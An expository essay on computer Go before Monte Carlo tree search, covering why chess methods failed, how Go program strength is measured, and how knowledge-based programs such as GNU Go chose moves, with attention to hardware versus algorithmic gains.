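# Computer Go before and after Monte Carlo tree search: how much was insight and how much was hardware

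## Why Go resisted the methods that worked in chess

Researchers began working on programs to play the board game Go around 1960, and for more than four decades the results were poor. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Within a few years, the researcher Martin Müller beat Many Faces of Go, a leading Go program, after giving it twenty-nine handicap stones (extra stones that the weaker player puts on the board before play starts). *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) reports this game but cautions that an opponent who knows a program's weaknesses can beat it easily. Even so, nobody could have beaten a strong chess program after giving it a comparable head start.

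In 2006 programmers introduced two related algorithms that guide a search by playing large numbers of fast, random games to the end. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) reported that programs had since improved from weak amateur to strong amateur master level on the full board, and had reached professional level on a small one. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which added neural networks to this kind of search, beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one.

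Researchers disagree about how much of the progress in fields such as computer chess and Go to credit to ideas. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and that they mostly came in small steps. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) give more credit to hardware in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, where they calculate that factors other than computing power explain only 12 percent of the variation in chess programs' strength. Yet they describe the Go advance of 2006 as an algorithmic improvement. If that is right, Go is an exception both to the pattern of small steps and to the dominance of computing power seen in chess, and the reasons lie partly in what held earlier Go programs back.

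### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a square grid. The full board has 19×19 intersections. Players also use 13×13 and 9×9 boards for study and shorter games, and programmers use them as easier tests. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent may capture them.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a block, and the empty points next to a block are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy block captures the block and removes it. Most rule sets forbid suicide, meaning a move that captures nothing and leaves the player's own block without a liberty.

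The idea of a living group follows from these rules. Suppose a black group encloses a single empty point, called an eye. White can fill all the outside liberties and then play in the eye, because that last move captures the group. If the group has two separate eyes, it is permanently alive, because a white stone in either eye is suicide while the other is open. Stones that cannot escape capture are dead, but the opponent rarely bothers to capture them. Instead, the players agree on which stones are dead when the game is over and remove them then.

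The game ends when both players pass. Chinese rules count each side's living stones plus its territory, the empty points it surrounds. Japanese rules count territory and captured stones. The two results seldom differ by more than a point. White also receives a few points, called komi, for moving second. The ko rule prevents the most common endless loop: if a stone has just captured a single stone, the opponent must play somewhere else before recapturing.

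### How chess programs turned speed into strength

A game tree contains every way a game can continue. The root is the present position, each branch is a legal move, and each node below the root is the resulting position. A program that could follow every branch to the end of the game could then use minimax to work backwards from the results. Minimax gives a position the highest value among the positions that can follow it if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. Chess is much too large to search completely, so chess programs stop after a certain number of moves and estimate the result.

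The estimate comes from a static evaluation function, "static" because it scores the position as it stands and plays no further moves. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, gives the usual form as a weighted sum:

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s)

s is the position, each f measures one feature, and each c sets how much that feature counts. In chess, the features include the pieces each side has, the number of moves open to them, the safety of the king and control of the centre. The count of pieces matters most. A computer can calculate the sum almost instantly, and it is a decent guide provided no capture is about to change it. Chess programs can usually ensure this by searching further until the position is quiet.

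Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer as minimax with far less work. Say a program is choosing between two moves. The opponent's replies to the first lead to scores of 3 and 6, so that move is worth 3. The program then finds a reply to the second move that leads to a score of 2. It can skip the remaining replies, because the opponent can already hold the second move to 2 and the first is worth 3.

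Alpha-beta's saving depends on looking at good moves first. If each position has w legal moves and the search goes d plies deep (a ply is one move by one player), minimax scores w^d positions at the bottom of the tree. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta scores only w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. For ten moves and six plies, that is 1,999 positions instead of a million, so the same effort searches about twice as deep.

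Chess programmers could therefore rely on faster processors to make their programs stronger. A faster machine scores more positions in the same time and so searches deeper, and Bouzy and Cazenave note that experiments in chess had already linked deeper search to stronger play. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, examined about half a million positions a second, and Deep Blue examined 200 million. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), an essay on the history of computer chess, traces the best programs from about 1500 points in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011 on the Elo scale, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. The rise is almost linear, with no long stall like the one in Go. Programs also improved over those years, so the ratings alone don't show how much of the gain came from hardware.

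### Many moves, and no cheap way to score a position

The most visible difference is the number of moves. After one move by each side, chess has 400 possible positions and Go about 130,000. Gelly and colleagues estimate that a player has around 200 legal moves in a typical Go position and 37 in a typical chess position, and that a game lasts about 300 turns in Go and 57 in chess. The editorial of the *ICGA Journal*'s 2002 special issue on computer Go cited the width of the game tree when it called chess-style full-board search "powerless in Go".

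Go's larger branching factor, w, does make search harder. With perfect move ordering, each further ply multiplies the work by about the square root of w, which is six in chess and fourteen in Go. A processor a thousand times faster therefore adds almost four plies in chess and about two and a half in Go. That difference would explain slower progress in Go, but not forty years of weak play.

The larger problem was the evaluation function. Bouzy and Cazenave describe the one a newcomer would write, which scores +1 for every black stone and every empty point with only black neighbours, −1 for the same in white, and 0 for anything else. It is fast, and it is correct once the players have filled the board enough to settle every point. Human players stop long before that, after roughly 60, 120 and 250 moves on the 9×9, 13×13 and 19×19 boards. A program that uses this count has to play on to about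 move 160, 340 and 720, which is further than any search reaches.

To score a position before the game is played out, a program must determine which stones are dead. Dead stones count for the other side, so mistaking ten dead black stones for living ones shifts the score by twenty points. Determining whether a group is dead is hard because the program has to check whether neighbouring blocks can connect, how many eyes the group can make, whether it can break out, and whether it can capture the stones around it before they capture it. Several of these checks require small searches of their own, so the evaluation function, which allows a chess program to stop searching, itself required many searches in Go.

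The cost shows up in the speeds that van der Werf (2005), in *AI techniques for the game of Go*, reports. Go programs evaluated 10 to 20 positions a second when chess programs evaluated millions. Some idealised arithmetic gives a feeling for what this meant. Allow three minutes for a move and assume perfect ordering. A chess program that scores a million positions a second completes a search of ten plies. A Go program with an equally fast evaluation would complete six. At 20 positions a second it completes two, and a machine a thousand times faster would raise that only to four. On these assumptions the slow evaluation costs as much depth as the wide board does. (Real Go programs did not search the full width of the tree; they picked out a handful of plausible moves, with the risk of leaving out the right one.)

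The slow evaluation was also unreliable. Gelly and colleagues put the best hand-made evaluations at beginner level. They point out that a lead in territory, the nearest thing Go has to a lead in pieces, is often gained by accepting a worse strategic position elsewhere, and that a stone placed early can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. In a ladder, for example, one player chases a block diagonally across the board, threatening capture at every step, and the outcome depends on whether the block meets a friendly stone in its path, perhaps fifteen lines away. A person who knows the pattern can see the outcome at a glance, but a full-board search of a few plies stops long before the ladder ends.

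Go also resisted these methods because it has few quiet positions where a program can stop searching and evaluate the board. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006), which introduced one of the two new algorithms, notes that even when no capture is available, most positions are still unsettled.

### The evidence of the small board

Chess methods also failed on a smaller Go board, Coulom observes, so the size of the game cannot be the whole explanation. Go on a 9×9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of legal moves per turn, yet chess-style programs still lost to experienced players.

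Later counts support the comparison. Tromp and Farnebäck's *Combinatorics of Go* (2016) gives the exact number of legal positions for every square board up to 19×19. The 9×9 board has about 1.04 × 10^38 and the full board about 2.08 × 10^170. Tromp's *John's Chess Playground* estimates about 4.8 × 10^44 for chess, which is between four and five million times as many as for 9×9 Go.

Bouzy and Cazenave had described the same anomaly in 2001, with rougher estimates. In the table below, which follows theirs, "game tree" means the number of nodes in the smallest tree that would solve the game. In Go-moku, players try to get five stones in a row.

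| Game | Legal positions | Game tree | Best program in 2001 against the best humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10^17 | 10^32 | Stronger |
| Othello | 10^30 | 10^58 | Stronger |
| Go, 9×9 | 10^40 | 10^85 | Much weaker |
| Chess | 10^50 | 10^123 | Equal or stronger |
| Go-moku, 15×15 | 10^100 | 10^80 | Game solved |
| Go, 19×19 | 10^160 | 10^400 | Much weaker |

Strength falls consistently as size grows only if the 9×9 Go and go-moku rows are left out. Bouzy and Cazenave blame the evaluation function for this, and reject the explanation that programmers had neglected the 9×9 board, which attracts far less interest than chess. They admit, though, that 9×9 competitions were too rare to show which program was best, so the evidence at that date was more expert judgement than match results. Van der Werf came to the same view four years later, writing that programs did nearly as badly on 9×9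 as on the full board, and so did Coulom in 2006.

### Better programs, faster machines, or both at once

A program can get stronger because its author improves it or because it runs on a faster machine. *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Grace's report, uses "algorithmic progress" to mean the first kind of gain, better performance from a fixed amount of hardware.

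Van der Werf's own work has clear examples of both. His program Migos used alpha-beta search to prove the result of perfect play on a 5×5 board. The proof took 55 days on a 66 MHz 486 processor and 2.7 hours on a 2 GHz Pentium IV, so the newer hardware made it almost 500 times faster. Raw speed accounted for a factor of only about 64. The rest came from memory, because the newer machine could store more of the positions it had already searched and so had about an eighth as many to examine.

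To measure the effect of a better program, van der Werf switched off one component, a routine that recognises territory the opponent can never take away. Without it, the search ran for more than two days on the same Pentium IV and still had not finished. That piece of Go knowledge therefore made the program at least seventeen times faster, even though it halved the number of positions examined per second. The ratio was similar on the 4×4 board, which Migos solved in fewer than 700,000 positions, compared with 14 million for an earlier program by Sei and Kawashima.

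In 2006 the chess program Deep Fritz played a match against the world champion Vladimir Kramnik on an ordinary dual-core processor. According to Plaat, it evaluated 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate, and still looked an average of 17 to 18 plies ahead in the middlegame.

Van der Werf thought that chess-like search by itself was unlikely to produce a strong Go player in the near future, even with faster machines. He thought hardware growth alone might let his program solve the 6×6 board in a little under twenty years.

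An advance may also depend on both insight and hardware, if the idea becomes useful only once machines are fast enough. A method that judges a position by averaging the results of thousands of quick random games is of little use on a computer that can play only thirty in the time available. Such an idea may look worthless when someone first tries it and brilliant fifteen years later, even though the program has hardly changed.

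This possibility makes it awkward to speak of a hardware share, the part of a gain in strength that comes from more computation rather than better programs. Suppose a new machine improves the old program by one rank, a new program on the old machine is also one rank better, and the new program on the new machine is eight ranks better than the old program on the old machine. Counting the machine first credits hardware with one rank and the program with seven, while counting the program first reverses the shares. Neither order is the correct one. One can still measure all four pairings of program and machine, but this requires a scale that covers both a weak program from the 1990s and a strong one from 2010.

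## How the strength of a Go program is measured

No single scale covers the whole history of computer Go. Evidence of a program's strength comes from human ranks, two internet servers, tournaments between programs and handicap games against strong players. Each measures something slightly different, and conversions between them are rough.

### Ranks, handicap stones and komi

Amateur ranks begin with kyu grades, which count down as a player improves. A beginner may be 20 or 30 kyu. After 1 kyu comes 1 dan, and the dan grades count up to about 7. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan with much smaller steps. The European Go Database, which holds the ratings of the European Go Federation, provisionally puts a 1-dan professional level with a 7-dan amateur, and a 9-dan professional only 2.4 amateur ranks higher.

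A difference of one amateur rank corresponds to one handicap stone. A 2 kyu is four ranks weaker than a 3 dan, so when they play, the 2 kyu places four stones before White's first move, and each player should win about half the games. Nine stones is the largest handicap that players normally accept, according to *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010).

Komi allows finer adjustments. White gets about 7.5 points in an even game and usually gives up nearly all of them in a handicap game. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) values a stone at 14 points, which makes komi worth about half a stone. This explains why a four-stone handicap makes up for 3.5 ranks in the European formula. Black would have moved first anyway, so only three of the stones are extra, and the missing komi adds about half a stone.

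### From win rates to Elo points

If one player is rated D Elo points above another, the stronger player's expected share of wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a lead of 100 points should win 64 percent of the games, because 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562 and 1 / 1.562 is 0.64. A lead of 200 points gives 76 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. The formula D = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)) converts a win rate P back into a lead D, so a player who wins 75 percent of the games is 191 points stronger.

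In the Elo formula, adding rating differences multiplies the odds of winning. If A beats B in four games out of five, and B beats C equally often, the odds are 4 to 1 in each pairing. The formula then predicts odds of 16 to 1 for A against C, which means A should win 94 percent of their games. This prediction is accurate only to the extent that one number describes a player's strength against every opponent.

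The Elo difference between adjacent ranks grows with playing strength. A handicap stone is worth roughly fourteen points on the board at any level, but beginners make mistakes that lose far more than that, so one stone often doesn't change who wins. Strong players are more consistent, so one stone decides more of their games. The European rating formula accounts for this. It makes each rank 100 points wide on its own scale and sets the weaker player's chance of winning at 1 / (1 + e^(D/a)), where D is the rating difference and a falls from 200 for a 20 kyu to 70 for a 7 dan. For a 1 dan, a is 100, so the chance of beating a 2 dan is 1 / (1 + e), or 27 percent, which corresponds to a difference of 174 Elo points.

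The European Go Federation left these settings almost unchanged from 1998 to 2020. Its *Rating System Commission* (2020) then proposed a new formula fitted to twenty years of results. The table shows both versions converted to Elo.

| Weaker player | European rating | Chance against a player one rank stronger (old formula) | One rank in Elo points (old formula) | One rank in Elo points (2020 proposal) |
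|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 100 | 38% | 87 | 34 |
| 10 kyu | 1100 | 34% | 116 | 51 |
| 1 dan | 2100 | 27% | 174 | 99 |
| 4 dan | 2400 | 24% | 204 | 139 |
| 7 dan | 2700 | 19% | 248 | 233 |

Under the old formula, the twenty ranks from 20 kyu to 1 dan add up to about 2,400 Elo points, and the six from 1 dan to 7 dan to about 1,200. A program that gains exactly one rank a year therefore appears to speed up when its progress is plotted in Elo.

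The two formulas also disagree widely in the range where the programs of 2006 to 2012 played. At 2 dan, one rank equals 183 points under the old formula and 110 under the proposed one, while Labelle derives 226 from the KGS server's formula. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in players' ratings. Labelle points out that these make real results look more even than they would if the ratings were exact, so a curve fitted to results will come out too low. The European scale has also drifted. The commission found signs that a 2 dan player in 2000 would have slipped to 1 dan by 2020 without playing any worse.

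These details affect estimates of how much hardware contributed. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso calculated each program's rank from its opponent's rank and the handicap, then converted it to a European rating. They also rated the human champion Shin Jinseo at 3800, but the European table stops at 2940 for a 9-dan professional. Their ratings therefore seem to come from more than one scale.

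### Ranks on the KGS server

KGS is an internet server where people and programs play each other. Once an administrator approves a program, KGS rates its games as it rates a person's. According to KGS's *Rating System Math*, the server finds the rank that makes a player's actual wins and losses most probable. It weights each game by its age and by how certain the opponent's rank is, and keeps repeating the calculation for everyone. Each handicap stone counts as one rank, though according to the same description this probably fails beyond a few stones, and rated games allow no more than six.

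A KGS rating is the best measure of a program's strength against ordinary human opponents, because it rests on many games against many people. Older estimates are much weaker evidence. Grace reports a warning from David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, that programs rarely entered human tournaments before they played on KGS and so had no proper ratings.

KGS ranks are relative. The server shifts the whole scale to keep the average rank of a group of reliable players, called anchors, constant. KGS's *Anchors* explains that their names are now secret because players who knew they were anchors began to play fewer rated games and chose days when they were in good form. The scale has no formal tie to any national one. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes it as slightly weaker than the European scale, close to the American and rather stronger than the Japanese.

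KGS doesn't control hardware either. Grace notes that programmers could run their programs on any machine and tended to use more impressive ones for important competitions, so a rising rank on KGS doesn't necessarily mean that the program itself improved.

A program's rank in fast games is also poor evidence of its strength in a game that lasts two hours, because fast games give people little time to read out a complicated fight. Zen, the leading program of the early 2010s, reached 6 dan in games with 15 seconds a move. The European federation does not rate games of under 30 minutes because their results are less consistent.

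### CGOS and tournaments between programs

Only programs can play on CGOS, the Computer Go Server. As computer-go.info's *Go Servers that support Go-playing bots* explains, a programmer connects a program from their own computer, and the server arranges its games and rates it. CGOS started with the 9×9 board and added the full board later. It can produce far more games than any series of matches against humans, and no human opponent can study a program's habits.

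CGOS fixes its rating scale by setting GNU Go at 1800. GNU Go is a free knowledge-based program, meaning one that relies on hand-written patterns, rules and local searches. The number is a convention, unrelated to 1800 on the European scale, which means 3 kyu. According to Hiroshi Yamashita, who runs the server, the time limit on the full board was 20 minutes until 2012 and 15 minutes from 2016, and the server did not operate in between (*CGOS max rating graph*, 2020). CGOS therefore has no ratings for the years just before neural networks took over.

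A more serious problem is that programs earn these ratings only by playing other programs. In January 2021 Rémi Coulom reconnected his program Crazy Stone with the same neural network and hardware as a version that had played about three years earlier. He expected almost the same strength, but the new version was rated 3618, about 450 points below the old version's 4065. He reported this in the discussion that began with Yamashita (2021), *CGOS source on github*.

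Coulom suspected that the cause was a change in the opponents. Programs based on random playouts (fast, random or nearly random games played to the end) used to beat GNU Go easily and lose easily to neural networks, so they were rated between the two. After these programs left, the neural networks' ratings depended more directly on games against GNU Go and could not rise as high. Yamashita had seen the same effect in human players of shogi, or Japanese chess. One leading woman professional was rated 1578 on all her games and 1286 when he left out her games against other women.

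Ratings can also mislead when program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Another contributor to the discussion, Brian Lee, imagined a rock-paper-scissors server with four programs, one always playing rock, one always playing paper and two always playing scissors. Rock gets the highest rating because it beats two of the other three programs. Go programs have blind spots of this kind. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, estimated that for some pairs of programs perhaps 30 percent of games entered a single complicated opening that one side consistently misplayed.

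Tournaments have the same weakness and far fewer games. They show which program did best that day, but not whether the whole field was strong. The monthly tournaments on KGS, which began in 2005, also varied in board size and time limit, according to *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*, so one month's winner is hard to compare with the next. Programs sometimes lost for reasons unrelated to their play. The organiser of the *Nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* forgot to tell one programmer that the server's address had changed, and the program was absent and lost a game on time.

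### Handicap games against strong players

Handicap games are almost the only way to compare programs from the 1990s with human ranks. Go Intellect won the World Computer Go Championship in 1994, then lost all three games against strong young players who gave it fifteen stones. A fair handicap is one stone per rank, so if those players were about 6 dan, as opponents in this yearly challenge usually were, fifteen stones would have been fair for a 10 kyu player. Go Intellect was probably weaker than that, but three losses are limited evidence, because a 10 kyu program would lose three fair games in a row one time in eight.

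The British Go Association reports that by 1998 strong players could give programs 25 to 30 stones and still win. In *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, Müller (2001) explains how he gave Many Faces of Go 29 stones in August 1998 and won by six points. Müller, a 6-dan amateur, first scattered stones around the board to look for weaknesses and then started complicated fights. The program fought back on equal terms when it could have played safe and kept most of its lead, and it lost two large groups. A few months later it won the Ing Cup, the leading tournament for programs.

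Taken at face value, that game puts one of the best programs in the world at 24 kyu, which is implausibly low. The history of HandTalk, another leading program, helps to explain the result. According to Nick Wedd's list of games between people and programs on computer-go.info, HandTalk beat two of three players of about 6 dan in 1995 after taking thirteen stones, which suggests it was 8 kyu or better. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, who was only 5 kyu, gave it 17 or 20 stones (the list has both figures) and still won, which suggests it was 22 kyu or worse. Gailly may have played a weaker, commercial version, and he had also spent many games learning how to exploit it. Wedd thinks such practice can be worth nine stones or more.

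Wedd adds that programs became harder to trap from 2008, when all the leading ones used random playouts and so didn't always repeat their mistakes. It was still possible to trap them in 2009. At that year's Taiwan Open, whenever a person and the program MoGo each won at least one game, the person lost the first and won the rest.

The estimated size of the jump after 2006 depends heavily on which earlier games are used for comparison. In August 2008 MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap. At one stone per rank, that puts MoGo at around 1 kyu, though Kim guessed 2 or 3 dan. This is a gain of 23 ranks over Müller's game, but only about five over HandTalk's results in 1997, when it won with eleven stones against players who had not practised against it. The larger figure partly reflects that the new programs were harder to exploit, which was a real improvement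 but one that most opponents would never have noticed.

Hardware is another source of confusion in these matches. Grace could not readily find what machines or time limits the programs of the 1990s had in the yearly challenge. Later records are better and show enormous differences. MoGo ran on 3,200 processor cores when it beat Kim, while Crazy Stone ran on eight a month later when it beat a 4-dan professional with an eight-stone handicap. In March 2008 MoGo played three 9×9 games against the professional Catalin Taranu and won only the one in which its 256-core machine worked.

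The matches also had very few games. Rimmel and colleagues report that MoGo beat the 9-dan professional Chou Chun-Hsun with a seven-stone handicap early in 2009. Wedd's list shows that MoGo lost the other three games of that series, and a few months later no program that played Chou at the same handicap beat him. One win in four is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 1 to 81 percent. The British Go Association says it is unclear how seriously professionals took these exhibition games.

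### How many games it takes to detect an improvement

Suppose a programmer changes a program and plays the new version against the old one. If the two are equally strong, the new version should win half the games, give or take some luck. The standard error measures the usual size of that luck. For a win rate near 50 percent over n games, it is

0.5 / √n

A common test is whether the new version's measured win rate is at least two standard errors above 50 percent. Suppose its true win rate is 52.5 percent, a gain of about 17 Elo points. For a result at that rate to pass, two standard errors (about 1/√n for n games) must be no more than 0.025, which requires at least 1,600 games.

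| True win rate | Gain in Elo points | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 191 | 16 |
| 60% | 70 | 100 |
| 55% | 35 | 400 |
| 52.5% | 17 | 1,600 |
| 51% | 7 | 10,000 |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many games. Even these counts are low, because a stronger version can fail the test through bad luck. With 1,600 games, a program whose true win rate is 52.5 percent will pass only about half the time. It needs about 3,600 games to pass five times out of six.

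At CGOS's old limit of 20 minutes per side, a full-board game could last 40 minutes, and 1,600 games played one after another could take more than six weeks. A programmer can shorten the test with faster games, a smaller board or more computers, but a change that helps in fast 9×9 games may not help in slow full-board games. Large gains take far fewer games to confirm. By the old European formula, a program that improves from 1 dan to 2 dan should beat its old version in 73 percent of games, and about 19 games are enough to show the improvement.

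## Programs built from expert knowledge, 1968 to 2006

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that to make a computer play reasonable Go, a programmer would need "to formalise the principles of good strategy, or to design a learning programme". The British Go Association's history of computer Go opens with this quotation, and most of the programs it describes took the first approach. Their programmers turned what good players know into rules and patterns, and added small searches where the rules were unreliable.

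### Influence, groups and patterns

Albert Zobrist's 1968 program, written for a thesis on pattern recognition, could barely beat a beginner. It estimated control of the board with an influence function, in which each stone radiates a value that shrinks with distance, positive for one colour and negative for the other, and the program adds up the values at every point. In 2001, Bouzy and Cazenave found such functions in most programs, though the rates of decay differed. In Many Faces of Go, a stone's influence four points away was a quarter of its influence one point away, and in Go Intellect it was an eighth.

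Influence shows roughly where each side is strong, but not whether a group will survive. In 1972 Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox began work on Interim.2, which analyzed groups and zones of the board and looked ahead only to check whether particular goals could be met. It beat a 22 kyu player. Jon Diamond's 1973 program, probably the first Go program to use alpha-beta search, played at about 20 to 25 kyu. Wilcox's later program Nemesis won a tournament for programs in 1984 and was the first program to enter a tournament for human players.

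Goliath, which won the Ing Cup every year from 1989 to 1991, relied heavily on stored patterns to recognise typical situations and suggest moves. HandTalk won four of the next six cups, and its successor Goemate won the Computer Olympiad's first full-board tournament in 2000. Go4++, later renamed Go++, won the Ing Cup in 1999. It gave each connection between two blocks a probability, whereas other programs classed the blocks as connected, separable or dependent on who moved first.

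By then the leading programs used similar methods: influence, patterns, a description of the groups on the board and many quick local searches. Most commercial developers kept the details secret. GNU Go is much better documented because anyone can read its code. It was also strong, winning all ten of its full-board games at the 2003 Computer Olympiad, according to the project's list of tournaments.

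### How GNU Go chose a move

GNU Go analysed the position, collected candidate moves, and gave each one a value in points. According to its manual, the program did a lot of local reading (searching through sequences of moves in one area) but had no full-board lookahead.

The analysis began with blocks, which GNU Go's *Worms and Dragons* calls worms. The program searched for a way to capture each block, stopping as soon as the block could reach five liberties. If it found one, it looked for moves that would prevent the capture.

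The next step was a first estimate of influence. GNU Go's *Influence Function* gives the values around a single stone of strength 100: 33 on the adjacent points, 11 at a distance of two in a straight line, and 3 at a distance of three. Other stones block the spread, and so do connections that the opponent cannot break.

The program then joined blocks into groups, or dragons, if patterns or a small minimax search showed that the opponent could not separate them. It treated a group as alive without further reading if the group belonged to an area of likely territory of at least about 25 points. For weak groups it ran a life-and-death search, in which patterns suggested the moves and other routines counted the eyes. If the search reached its limit on the number of positions, the program kept the result it had and marked it uncertain. Another module handled capturing races, in which two neighbouring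 groups of opposite colours can each survive only by capturing the other.

With the status of each group settled, GNU Go calculated influence again, this time leaving out the dead stones, and turned it into an estimate of territory. The first guess for each point was

value = ((w − b) / (w + b))³

where w is White's influence at the point and b is Black's. A value of 1 means certain white territory and −1 certain black territory. If w is 30 and b is 10, the value is 0.125, so the point counts as an eighth of a point for White. Cubing the fraction keeps disputed points close to zero.

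The program then made several corrections. It reduced each point's value to the lowest among its neighbours, because territory open on several sides is hard to keep. For areas of ten points or more, it also searched for ways the opponent could break in. In the manual's example, the search examined 41,952 positions in 0.73 seconds.

Separate modules then proposed captures, defences, connections, cuts and opening moves, and gave a reason for each. The most important module compared the board with a library of patterns, each in eight orientations. Many patterns had a condition, such as that a ladder must work, which the program checked with another local search.

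The GNU Go chapter on move generation describes how the program valued candidate moves. To find a move's territorial value, it estimated the territory with the opponent to play first everywhere, added the new stone, and estimated again. In one example, a move takes 16 points from the opponent and gains two, so it is worth 18. The program added a strategic value for changes in the safety of groups, then adjusted the total for good or bad shape. If two patterns rated a move's shape at 5 and 3, the program counted 6 instead of 8, because adding them in full could badly overvalue a move and made the program too hard to tune. It played the move with the highest final value. If no move was worth more than six points, it added a set of endgame patterns and valued the moves again.

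### How local mistakes spread

Each step used the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake could spoil all the later steps. If the program wrongly classed a black group as dead, the group stopped radiating influence, and the program counted the area around it as white territory. The white stones nearby then looked safer than they were, so moves that would protect them got a low value. A black move that would rescue the group might get no value at all, because the program had found no reason to play it.

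Bouzy and Cazenave describe a more explicit version of this in Indigo, Bouzy's own program. When Indigo classified a group as dead, it switched the group's colour and merged it with the surrounding enemy stones. It then searched the altered board for more dead groups, so one wrong classification could lead to another. Bouzy and Cazenave recommend very strict conditions for declaring a group dead.

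Some mistakes came from the shortcuts that kept the searches fast. A block with five liberties can still be doomed, and a group in a large area of likely territory can still die. According to its manual, GNU Go usually overestimated a group's ability to escape.

Splitting the board into local problems can cause a different kind of error, even when every local answer is right. Two white groups may each be safe because White can answer any attack on either one alone. If one black move attacks both, White can save only one. A search that looks at one group at a time will report both as safe. GNU Go's programmers knew about this problem and gave the program a special reason for moves that defend two blocks at once, and a module that searched for chains of threats leading to a capture. But each remedy covers one type of interaction, and groups on a Go board can affect each other in many ways.

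Bouzy, in *Associating domain-dependent knowledge and Monte Carlo approaches within a go program*, blames this division into sub-problems for Indigo's weak sense of the whole board. He adds that gaps in the program's knowledge were hard to fill because the pieces of knowledge affected one another, and that Indigo had become increasingly hard to improve. GNU Go's developers had the same problem. Their *Regression testing* describes a collection of test positions, each with one or more correct moves, which they used to check whether fixing one mistake had caused others.

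### What extra computing time bought

GNU Go had a level setting, 10 by default, that controlled how deeply it read in many of its local searches. Raising the level gave the same program more computation, as a faster processor would, so games between levels are fairly direct evidence of what hardware could add.

Ridgway (2004), in *statistical regression*, played twenty full-strength games between level 15 and level 10, and each side won ten. According to his table of win rates, twenty games are usually enough to detect a difference of two stones but not of one, so a large gain is unlikely but a gain of about one stone is possible.

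Other reports conflict. In *level of play*, Daniel (2004), one of GNU Go's developers, thought it fairly clear that the program was stronger at level 12 and stronger still at level 15, though the developers did not guarantee any improvement above level 10. The best support for his view comes from a 13×13 tournament run by Stefan Mertin and described in *13x13 CGoTournament 2002-03*, a message forwarded by Bump (2003). At level 10, GNU Go 3.2 did about as well as version 3.0, but at level 15 it rose to third place, behind Go4++ and Goemate. In this tournament, the extra reading improved GNU Go's results more than the upgrade from 3.0 to 3.2 did.

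On the full board, however, Baeckeroot (2007), in *regression at level 15*, suspected that GNU Go was weaker at level 15 than at level 10. In its level 15 games from the 2006 Olympiad, he saw terrible blunders that it did not make at level 10. He had tried only some of the test positions, since the full set would have taken his laptop about ten hours.

Surprisingly, deeper reading could make a program worse. One possible reason is that GNU Go's developers had tuned its patterns and values around the reading it did at the default level. If a deeper search changes the status of a few groups, rules that had compensated for shallow reading may start to cause mistakes.

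GNU Go's thinking time also rose steeply at higher levels. Doshay (2004), in *level of play*, quotes a test by Hiroshi Yamashita on an 850 MHz machine, where GNU Go at level 12 spent 8 minutes on one game and 54 minutes on another. Doshay also quotes a later message in the same discussion about an attempt at level 18 that had not produced a move after eight hours. If GNU Go made about 125 moves in the 54-minute game, eight hours is more than a thousand times its average thinking time per move. The machines may have differed, and the search at level 18 may have been an unusually bad case. But if processor speed doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes about twenty years.

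Changes to the program itself produced a small gain that was much easier to establish. In *100 game series*, Farneback (2003) reports that a newer version of GNU Go won 922 of 1,500 games (61.5 percent) against version 3.2. By Ridgway's table, that win rate corresponds to slightly more than half a stone.

David Doshay's SlugGo used extra hardware in another way, to add the full-board lookahead that GNU Go lacked. According to *10 games* (Doshay 2003), it considered GNU Go's three top-ranked moves and the move GNU Go would have chosen for the opponent. For each, it played out eight further moves, using GNU Go's first choice for both sides, and then judged the board by influence. It ran on a cluster of computers and used about a hundred times as much computation as GNU Go at level 10. A version that looked sixteen moves ahead gave GNU Go four handicap stones and won four games out of eight.

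The four-stone gain may not have come entirely from computation and a simple search. SlugGo predicted its opponent's replies with a copy of its opponent, so it could steer towards positions in which GNU Go would go wrong. Daniel had seen a similar effect in his own 9×9 experiments, where the gain was far larger against GNU Go than against other programs. A later version of SlugGo used 64 processors and searched eight moves at each of the first two steps, but its advantage over GNU Go disappeared. The wider search found better replies than the ones GNU Go would really play, so SlugGo no longer relied on GNU Go's mistakes.

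The British Go Association's history similarly says that processors kept getting faster during this period, but the methods of the best programs "did not scale well, if at all". A faster machine let these programs read local fights more deeply, but it did not supply a missing pattern, correct a badly chosen threshold or account for how two fights affected each other.

Hardware did help indirectly, though. The break-in search that took 0.73 seconds in GNU Go's manual would have taken over a minute on a machine a hundred times slower, and the program might run several such searches for one move. Faster machines also made it practical to test every change on a large set of positions. Games between levels don't measure this contribution, because they give more time to a program that already has its knowledge.

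### The Ing Challenge and the case for stagnation

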